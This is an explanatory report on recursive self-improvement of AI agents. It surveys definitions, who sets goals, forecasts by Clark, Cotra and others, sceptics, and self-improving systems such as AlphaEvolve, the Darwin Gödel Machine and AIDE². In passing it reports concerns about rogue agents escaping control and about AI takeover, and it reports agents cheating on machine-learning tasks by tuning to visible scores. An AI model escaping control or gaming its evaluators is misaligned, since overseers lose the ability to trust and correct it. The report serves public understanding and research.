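# Is recursive self-improvement of AI agents near, and how far do humans still set the agents' goals?

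## What do "recursive self-improvement" and "setting a goal" mean?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems improve how AI systems are made, so that each version is better than the last at producing the next. In the strict sense, this happens without human direction. The idea dates from the 1960s and was a thought experiment for most of its history. It became a practical question around 2025, when the companies that build large language models began handing software work to agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Agents now write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of the research. Practitioners disagree about how close this is to RSI and how much of the direction still comes from people, in good part because they define the terms differently.

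### From Good's machine to a program that rewrites itself

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that some later quotations leave out.

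Good's argument starts from a machine that beats everyone at everything. It doesn't cover a machine that codes faster than any engineer but is worse than a good scientist at picking research problems, which is roughly the present case. Before ultraintelligence, Good expected the best work to come from people and machines in very close partnership, with machines providing better speed and accuracy and people better imagination. He added that much of imagination, at least in chess, reduces to routine. People are still arguing about whether the same is true of "research taste".

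The word "unquestionably" is also too strong, because a machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better. If the first gain is 10 and each later gain is half the one before, the total never exceeds 20. The philosopher David Chalmers later named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis": a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

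Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the idea its best-known form in December 2008. *Recursive Self-Improvement* and its sequel, both blog posts, describe an AI that rewrites its own cognitive algorithms. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest from a bond. If the interest is spent each year, the total return grows in a straight line, y = mt, but if it is reinvested, the growth rate depends on what you already have, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential y = e^(mt). He didn't think such equations could really describe a self-improving AI, but used them to show that the future would contain a feedback loop that the past lacked. He expected the loop either to die out quickly or to run away, because steady growth in between would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. His example of dying out was a compiler (a program that translates code for a machine to run)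 that optimizes itself, gets one boost in speed and then never improves again.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated Good's thesis as a question of how many further improvements each improvement leads to. If the number is less than one, the process dies out. If it is slightly more than one, the result resembles ordinary economic growth, and if it is much more than one, the result is Good's explosion.

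### How companies build a model, and where AI can enter

A language model's abilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which nobody wrote by hand, so the image of a program editing its own source code fits today's models badly.

A company trains a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in stages. In pretraining, a training program runs huge amounts of text through the network and adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions of the next piece of text. The resulting model can continue a text but isn't much of an assistant. Post-training makes it useful, partly with human examples and ratings and partly with problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem, the program marks the answer, and training strengthens the patterns that led to correct answers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*,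 credits training on checkable problems with many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. The company then evaluates the model's abilities and dangers before releasing it, though its own staff may get it earlier.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, divides the human work around these stages into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

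AI can help at any of these points. A model can filter or generate training data, write problems for post-training, grade the answers, draft the tests, and write nearly all the code in between. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), calls it plausible that models already help create better training data for the next generation. In each case an old model helps make a new one, which may share neither weights nor code with it, so Salvaggio has reason to ask what the "self" in self-improvement is. The most workable answer is in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), which applies the term to the whole research system of models, laboratories, computing power, tests and any human researchers.

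One part of an agent, its harness, does resemble Yudkowsky's picture. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines the harness as everything around a model that turns it into an agent: its instructions, tools and memory, and the code that decides when it should stop. A model is an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, rather than answering once. The harness consists of ordinary files, so an agent can open and rewrite them.

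Every such loop also needs an evaluator, which determines whether a change counts as an improvement. The evaluator may be a set of software tests, a proof checker, another model acting as judge, or a person. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement, because a change can only be better by some standard.

### One term, several thresholds

AI companies disagree on what "recursive self-improvement" means. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some use the term whenever AI contributes to improving models, and others only when AI improves them fully autonomously.

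On the loosest reading, RSI has been happening for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told ABC News that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. In June 2026, the DeepLearning.AI article *RSI Is the New AGI* quoted OpenAI's statement that it sees "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, which makes sense only if RSI comes in degrees. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more cautious in autumn 2025. In a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, he wrote that the field had not reached self-improving AI, only "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

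*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a more demanding definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. A rising share of AI-written code doesn't establish that this is happening, and neither does a better version of one component. The paper reserves the term "autonomous" RSI for systems that do much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing successive improvements with limited human direction, and it requires anyone who uses the term to specify where humans remain involved. Whether this kind of RSI is near is an open empirical question.

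Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, uses the term in much the same way. How near such a system is can only be forecast. Anthropic writes in its essay, "We are not there yet," but adds that such a system could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

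Chen and colleagues use a stricter definition still. In what they call a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review. For open-ended RSI, the system must also be able to change the criteria by which it judges improvement. Nearly all the papers in their survey fall well short of this, because they study improvement against a fixed external evaluator, usually with people auditing the outcome. The survey covers only what the big laboratories publish about their work, so it may understate the most advanced work. Still, RSI looks a good deal further off on this definition than on any of the others.

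So OpenAI and Anthropic could agree on the facts even though, at about the same time, OpenAI reported early signs of RSI and Anthropic said nobody had achieved it.

### Six decisions that can all count as "setting the goal"

"Humans still set the goals" is just as ambiguous. Anthropic explains the idea by comparing it to an employee's career. A beginner gets a task, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced employee gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and works out the approach alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. The comparison is useful, but it leaves out who defines success and who accepts the result.

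To see these decisions separately, suppose a company spends $10 million on each training run of a mid-sized model, and a manager asks an agent to make the next run cheaper without making the model worse.

| Level | The decision in this case | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Doing a step | Write the code that stores some of the model's numbers with fewer digits, run it, time it | Agent |
| Choosing the method | Try fewer digits before trying, say, to remove repetitive training data | Agent |
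| Choosing the experiment | Test the change on three small models, and pick the comparison that would show whether the saving holds at full size | Agent, within a computing budget from the manager |
| Choosing the problem | Work on training cost at all, and not on reliability or safety | Manager |
| Defining success | Accept a change if cost falls by 10% and scores on a fixed set of tests do not drop | Manager |
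| Deciding what to keep or deploy | Put the change into the real $10 million run | Manager, after reading the agent's report |

Anthropic runs a real test much like this one. It gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code has, and Anthropic cautions against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. The difference between the models is still striking. But Anthropic fixed the goal and the measure before Claude began, so the test is evidence only about the top three rows of the table.

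Agents have been taking over more of the manager's work. Around the start of 2026, Scientific American still listed experiment design among the things AI systems relied on humans for. In April 2026, Anthropic published a safety research project in which Claude agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. This is only one project, and its result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so it shows that agents can design experiments (the third row), but not that they routinely do.

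The "Defining success" row deserves particular attention because the definition of success implicitly sets much of the goal. Suppose the manager's fixed tests are all in English. The agent could then save money by dropping most of the Turkish text, pass every test, and return a model that is nearly useless in Turkish. The manager's choice of tests would have left Turkish out of the goal without anyone deciding that it didn't matter. Chen and colleagues admit that their classification takes the objective as given and does not capture whether it is still the right one. They divide the human job of direction-setting into verifying results, where a stronger evaluator might replace a person, and choosing what to evaluate, which their ranking of evaluators doesn't cover.

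The loop closes in the last row. If the company lets every change that passes the tests go straight into the next real run, no step in the cycle needs a person. The agent is still pursuing the manager's goal, by the manager's measure, perhaps months after the manager last looked, so a closed loop can run entirely on human goals. Conversely, a human can nominally choose the goal while the agent supplies the options, as when an agent proposes ten problems every Monday and the manager picks one.

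Companies rarely specify which of these rows they mean. In November, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a statement, apparently Anthropic's, about a future in which Claude discovers "compute multipliers" (changes that get more out of the same computing power) "entirely by itself". This future is close to the invented case. The statement could mean that Claude will handle the top three rows without help, which is close to what Anthropic's speed test already shows, or that Claude will also decide which savings are worth having and put them into use.

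### Who directs the work, and whether progress feeds on itself

The table doesn't show whether a cheaper training run leads to a better agent that finds the next saving faster. That question is separate from who directs the work and needs different evidence.

Burtsev defines recursive self-improvement precisely, using a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, R = χa/σ. *a* is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the successor system, and σ is how fast further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next, and when R is below 1, it fades. For example, if *a* = 2 and σ = 1, a gain grows when 60% of it gets through (R = 1.2), but fades when human reviewers can't keep up and only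 40% does (R = 0.8). These values are invented, and existing benchmarks do not yet measure the real ones.

The formula includes neither autonomy nor speed. Burtsev points out that χ can be high even with many people involved, if they check and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently, and low in a highly autonomous workflow whose outputs keep failing their tests. In the simplest version of the model, more chips and money speed up progress without changing R, so a steep curve on a benchmark chart isn't enough to determine R.

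In the training-cost example, gains can compound even if the manager stays in charge of the bottom three rows permanently. Suppose the agent saves 10%, the company spends the money on a better model, and that model finds a further 15%, and its successor 20%. Each improvement helps produce the next, though a human picked every target. Anthropic thinks AI development is probably heading into a future of this kind, with compounding gains while people go on setting research directions and judging results. Gains can also shrink after agents replace the manager and choose the problems, write the tests and deploy the changes themselves. They might save 20%, then 8%, then 3%, as the easy savings run out. AI would be directing all of the work, but the improvement would die out, as it does with Yudkowsky's compiler.

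## Who says it is near, who doubts it, and where do they disagree?

Anthropic's June essay describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls, perhaps because more data and computing power don't produce good research judgment, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the work and the gains compound, but people still direct the research. In the third, full recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own successors, and only the supply of computing power limits the pace of progress. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, because no capability it measures has begun to level off. It thinks we are heading for the second future. It calls the third "plausible" but gives neither a probability nor a date.

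The company most closely tied to the claim of near-term recursive self-improvement officially expects something short of it. Several individuals, including one of the essay's two authors, make stronger predictions.

### Forecasts of 2027 and 2028

A month before the essay came out, its co-author Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that there was a 60% or greater chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028. By this he meant an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor unaided. He didn't expect one in 2026, but thought a model below the frontier might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, as a proof of concept.

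Clark argues that AI advances mostly when people scale up a system, see what breaks and fix it, and that AI can already do much of this engineering, perhaps all of it. He concedes that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas. He says nothing has matched Move 37, a startlingly original move that the AlphaGo program played in a game of Go ten years earlier, and he counts this as a mild sign against his own view. But he thinks AI can improve itself without such ideas, only more slowly.

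OpenAI has set a target rather than made a forecast. ABC News reports that in September 2026 the company announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated AI "researcher" by March 2028. Elon Musk gave no date when he said in March that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" for his company xAI's Grok models. Anthropic and OpenAI could say the same. His remark doesn't establish whether the people still in the loop choose the goals.

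Forecast dates moved closer in November, after the nonprofit evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimating that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She added that if the acceleration compounds, what she called a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI that beats the best people at practically everything) within a year.

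Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, projects from Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. He adds that near-full automation would be plausible by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The projection assumes that a trend inside one company will continue, but it may not, since people tend to hand over the easiest tasks first.

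Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is more cautious than the title of his post *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) suggests. He puts the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 below 50%, but not far below, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as a possibility. His view is moderate compared with that of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who, he reports, sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

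### What moved the forecasts

A "superhuman AI researcher" is, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. The term comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI this capable in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

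The change was sudden, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their timelines had barely moved. METR's report was the biggest reason for the revision. Even with the settings of the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The group then tried several forecasting methods and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. These dates are fairly close together, but most of the methods start from data about Anthropic, so an error in those data would shift the dates together.

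Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, moved his forecast earlier and for a different reason. In Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from spring 2026, he almost doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 because he had seen agents do software work that would take a person months or years, in cases where they could easily check the result and keep trying. He still found their taste and judgment "quite bad" in many fields, and improving more slowly than their other abilities. Poor judgment was also the biggest obstacle when he tried to automate small safety research projects. Greenblatt is not always optimistic about AI progress, and in Redwood's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* he had expected events to clearly falsify Anthropic's prediction by the middle of 2027.

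Cotra had also revised her expectations well before METR's report. In January, she forecast AI models' time horizon for the end of the year, meaning the length of task that a model completes half the time. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a model released soon after the forecast had already reached about 12 hours, half of what she had predicted, although the estimate's uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours.

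That spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd still thought it was too early to tell, and estimated that AI was making researchers more productive but speeding up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind because of AI's success in mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without first learning to ask deep questions or open up new fields. He argues that AI research needs those abilities less than mathematics does, because AI companies want recipes that work and don't care about theory for its own sake. He doesn't think today's models can simply take over office work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, repeats his long-held view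 that they are less productive because they learn poorly.

| Forecaster | Earlier view | Revised view |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | About 15% for full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | A bit below 30%, in spring 2026 |
| Cotra | Time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 100 hours is not unreasonable, as Clark reports her view |
| Kokotajlo, in Lifland and colleagues | 50% for a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Likely in 2027 |
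| Todd | Something like human-level AI and an intelligence explosion in 3–4 years, or 1–2 if progress accelerates | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research plausible by the end of 2027 |
| Patel | Superintelligence "the better part of a decade" away | By 2030, and AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years |

All five moved in the same direction, but they read one another's work, and three of the revisions came within about a week of METR's report. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than five independent revisions would be. Mowshowitz thinks many people changed their views late, because the companies had been describing this pace for months. The earlier revisions by Greenblatt and Cotra deserve more weight on this point, since they rested on tests of models that anyone could use.

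### The doubters

Most of the sceptics don't give dates. The editors of The Batch, the newsletter that ran *RSI Is the New AGI*, call RSI "distant" and think it probably needs several breakthroughs. Their article quotes Arun Rao, who teaches at UCLA and expects "a longer journey than Anthropic expects", and Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, who points to "data and compute bottlenecks". It also quotes the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who is "not that RSI pilled compared to some of y'all". In these remarks, none of the three denies that RSI could happen, and Brundage only compares himself with people who expect it very soon.

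John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, told the Associated Press that years of trying to get models to train and improve new AI systems had produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute answered that the companies are now much closer to such leaps, citing Anthropic's charts showing AI doing more and more of the research. Both could be right, since Thickstun was describing the results so far and Aguirre was describing the trend.

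Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford and was about to join OpenAI, gave Der Spiegel two reasons for doubt (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). In his view, people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and AI isn't yet good enough at checking its own results. An AI that can't tell good work from bad may get stuck after a single loop.

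The same article includes a forecast from Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia. He has good reason to be optimistic, as he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI. In July he put the chance of such a system at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Clark puts the chance at 60% by the end of 2028, only about five months after Clune's two-year mark. They are forecasting similar enough milestones for this to be a real disagreement.

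Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, accepts that thousands of agents now do useful work at the big companies but doubts that this leads to true recursive self-improvement. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) argues that the result is instead "lossy self-improvement", in which AI can automate only a narrow part of research, each additional parallel agent adds less, and resource shortages slow everyone down. He suspects that much of the alarm comes from an anxious, competitive culture in San Francisco, though he admits that the laboratories may have seen breakthroughs they haven't published. He also quotes Richard Ngo, who complains of "bandwagoning" and predicts that superintelligence won't arrive within eight years, but that progress will be fast enough for people who expect it soon to feel vindicated.

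### A survey of 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the closest thing to a poll of experts, though its interviews predate most of these forecasts. In August and September 2025, the team invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

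Seventeen people described a similar path, in which AI gets very good at coding and then at AI research. They disagreed about what would happen next and about timing, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the companies.

The interviewers found many of the participants by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and checking workshops on self-improving models. Ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. People who had already thought about the subject, and found it important enough to discuss for an hour, were therefore much more likely to be included. Field and colleagues also looked for critics, but the figure of 20 out of 25 still can't be generalized to AI researchers as a whole.

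The interviewers defined the systems for participants as ones "able to meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. They kept the definition broad to avoid leading anyone. Such systems plainly existed by the end of 2026, so someone could have worried about them in 2025 without expecting AI to build its successors alone.

Field and colleagues reported that all but two of the experts were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an intelligence explosion as though it would naturally follow from automating AI research. The two exceptions disliked the term. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) made the finding sound firmer, reporting that all but two said such automation could lead to an intelligence explosion.

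### The call to slow down, and the charge of marketing

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI development. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, had quit the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government for regulation. Within a day of Amodei's call, rival company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk publicly agreed (Isaac, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, 2026).

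Amodei wrote that risk prevention needed time to catch up with capabilities, and that even after a slowdown "progress will still seem fast". His most specific warning, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*, was that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. This warning is about what agents might do if they escape control, and it includes no date for AI that builds its own successors. In calling for a slowdown, he also assumes that the people running a few companies can still decide how fast AI improves.

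Critics suspect that claims of near recursive self-improvement (RSI) are a sales pitch. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing" in Anthropic's June essay, along with many sincere beliefs. The editors of The Batch wrote that science-fiction scenarios work well for scaring people or getting money out of them. The suspicion grew in November, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Salvaggio discussed METR's report alongside the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic hoped for, and noted that the company had redacted the evidence METR found most useful. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) made the same point about Anthropic's incentives but still concluded that a crude form of RSI is already under way.

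The companies' own caveats are the best reply. In the June essay, Anthropic writes that an eightfold rise in code per engineer is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, and that its staff probably overestimate how much Claude helps them. OpenAI said in September that rapid RSI isn't necessarily "an outcome we should pursue" and made any decision to proceed depend on human control and democratic choice. Clark told Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, that Anthropic publishes such findings to give people a sense of what is coming.

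The caveats are some evidence against the marketing charge, because a company that only wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to volunteer that its headline number is inflated. The calls for a slowdown are weaker evidence. A warning that a product may soon be too powerful also advertises its power, and Anthropic expects to pause only if the other leading developers verifiably do the same, which nobody can yet arrange. The marketing charge also doesn't explain why Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project, who sell no models, have come to similar conclusions. The charge matters most where outsiders have to rely on data that only Anthropic holds, and several of the November forecasts rely on such data.

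### Disagreements about facts and about words

The disagreements are about what counts as recursive self-improvement, whether AI can choose research directions, whether AI has already sped up progress, and what might limit it.

Much of the disagreement over what counts comes from using the same terms for different things. When The Batch calls RSI distant, its editors mean a loop that AI manages entirely, so they aren't contradicting OpenAI's "early signs". Forecasters also use "timelines" in different ways. Mowshowitz lists six events that people may be counting down to, from the first system with some particular ability to human extinction. The superhuman AI researcher milestone compares AI alone with people alone, so AI could reach it while people working with it still added something, such as a good choice of problem. Some forecasts that seem opposed are also compatible. Clark could be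 right that AI will be able to do AI research unaided by the end of 2028 even if Ngo is right that there will be no superintelligence for eight years. Ngo's forecast does conflict with Patel's view on superintelligence.

The two camps largely agree that AI is currently weak at setting direction. Anthropic reports "large performance gaps" when Claude has to use judgment in choosing goals, and Clark, Greenblatt and Yang describe similar weaknesses. The camps disagree about whether the gap will close and how much it matters if it doesn't. Anthropic suggests that AI may eventually learn research taste, as it learned to explain jokes. It adds that progress would compound even without taste, because each person would steer far more work. Salvaggio answers that skill at tasks a program can mark doesn't carry over to the rest of self-improvement, and cites an experiment in which agents given real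 research questions failed to notice when an approach wasn't working. Researchers who build these systems also disagree. Lambert had an AI model summarise a podcast whose host asked three of them when AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive. John Schulman said about two years, which Beren Millidge found plausible without giving a date of his own. Charlie O'Neill said five to ten years, because deciding which experiment to run next is hard.

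Two months after Lambert's post, Cotra estimated very tentatively that researchers at Anthropic might already be working about ten times as fast. If she and Schulman mean the same kind of speed-up, one of them is badly wrong, and only measurement can show which. The size of the overall speed-up is also a question of fact. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. That is well below what METR's estimate implies. Cotra and Anthropic disagree more narrowly, over whether the company has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She thinks it has, while Anthropic states in its stock-market filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

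People who agree on everything else can still expect different futures because they disagree about what will limit AI progress. Mowshowitz concludes from METR's report that there is no clear bottleneck to further acceleration. Barnett expects data and computing power to limit it, and Anthropic already finds that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Lambert thinks AI will soon make the cycle of designing and testing experiments ten times faster. But he doesn't expect the same speedup in forming hypotheses and building intuition, and each further gain from scaling takes far more computing power than the last. He therefore expects self-improvement mainly to keep progress going as the need for computing power grows.

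## How do self-improving AI systems work, and what do people still fix in advance?

Outsiders can't inspect the self-improvement loops that the big AI companies run, but researchers have published more than a hundred smaller systems, many in enough detail to show what each part does. In nearly all of these systems, an agent or a model proposes a change, an evaluator scores the result, and the system applies a rule to keep or discard the change.

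```
# people choose these before the run
system   = starting version
improver = agent that proposes changes
evaluate = tasks plus a scoring rule
budget   = limit on time or money

best_score = evaluate(system)
while budget remains:
    candidate = improver.change(system, earlier_results)
    score = evaluate(candidate)
    if score > best_score:
        system, best_score = candidate, score
```

This loop improves the system but leaves the improver unchanged. Good's argument holds only if the improved system also takes over the improver's job and does it better. The published systems differ mainly in which of the four items at the top can change during the run.

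### Programs that improve while the agent stays the same

Autoresearch, an open-source project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, is almost exactly the loop above. An agent edits the code that trains a language model from random weights, and keeps each edit that makes the model better at predicting text. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of cheating by agents on machine-learning tasks, the agent starts with ready-made scripts for training the model and preparing the data. People chose this starting code and the measure used to judge each edit. The edits improve the model being trained, but they don't make the agent better at research.

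AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works on a pool of programs. A user describes the problem in words and usually supplies a starting program and an evaluator. A language model then alters some of the better programs, a step that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens to mutation in natural selection. The evaluator scores the altered programs, and the best of the correct ones go back into the pool. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the selection also favours variety, for example in program length or complexity, so that the descendants of one early success don't fill the pool.

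Some of the results have gone back into AI development. In their July survey, Chen and colleagues report that Google used AlphaEvolve's discoveries to speed up matrix multiplication, schedule work in its data centres and simplify chip circuits. They consider this the clearest example so far of AI's output compounding. But a faster way to multiply matrices doesn't directly make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next algorithm.

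*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would steer it towards valid solutions. Many details of what they wanted became clear only once they saw early results. So people who set a goal in advance may still revise it several times as the system produces results.

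### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Long before language models, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for a realistic AI system. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test, so the system makes the change first and the new version is then scored on a coding benchmark.

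The machine starts with a deliberately simple coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive of agents, even if it scores worse than its parent. The machine then picks the next parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. Every agent has some chance of being picked, because a mediocre version may lead to a very good one several generations later.

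After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks in real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents' changes to themselves included better editing tools and a way to review their own work. These results are from 2025, and the now very old Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the rewriting, so the scores matter less than two comparisons by Zhang and colleagues. The machine did worse when the original agent made all the modifications, and it also did worse without the archive.

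People set the benchmarks and the rules for picking parents and maintaining the archive in advance, and these stayed fixed, as did the language model's weights. Zhang and colleagues say their framework could in principle let agents rewrite the code that trains the model, but they left that for later because of the cost.

They also assume that an agent with a higher coding score is better at improving itself, since rewriting a harness is a coding task. The assumption is reasonable, but some high-scoring agents produce descendants that perform worse than expected. One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes.

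Weco AI's AIDE², described in September 2026, applies the idea to research rather than general coding. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets some code and a score to raise, and edits the code until it has spent a fixed sum of money. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's harness and keeps the rewrite only if the resulting agent beats the best one so far.

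The tasks cover training models, solving combinatorial puzzles and improving the harnesses of other agents. The research agent sees a public score while it works, but the outer loop evaluates it by a private score on data the agent never sees. This makes it harder for an agent to win by tuning its answers to the visible test. The fixed budget also prevents an agent from winning just by using more resources.

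In an eight-day run without human intervention, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The best private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt. The final agent rotates among five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution so far. It also replaces the full history in each prompt with a short summary, which makes prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, and leaves more of the budget for new attempts. Some of the changes did nothing, including a rule meant to avoid lucky high scores, which never altered a choice when the team replayed it.

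Despite the paper's title, no agent in this run rewrote itself, as agents do in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The outer-loop agent did the rewriting, ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and stayed as Weco's staff had built it. The research agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Srikanth and colleagues call the run recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits.

The seven accepted rewrites are also weaker evidence than they appear. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate how many changes a loop would accept if no proposal helped and the scores differed only by noise. The second version tested would have a 1 in 2 chance of getting the highest score so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. With 99 proposals, the expected number of accepted changes is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. AIDE² accepted seven in its main run,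 and two and four in two further runs. The calculation assumes that the errors in different scores are unrelated, so it provides a baseline for comparison but doesn't establish whether AIDE²'s accepted changes helped.

The tests on new tasks are much better evidence, because those tasks weren't used to choose the agents. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat the one that Weco's staff had built. One benchmark, improving a weather-forecasting model, was unlike any of the selection tasks. But an earlier agent from the same run did better than the final one on two of the four.

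### Models that write their own exercises or mark their own answers

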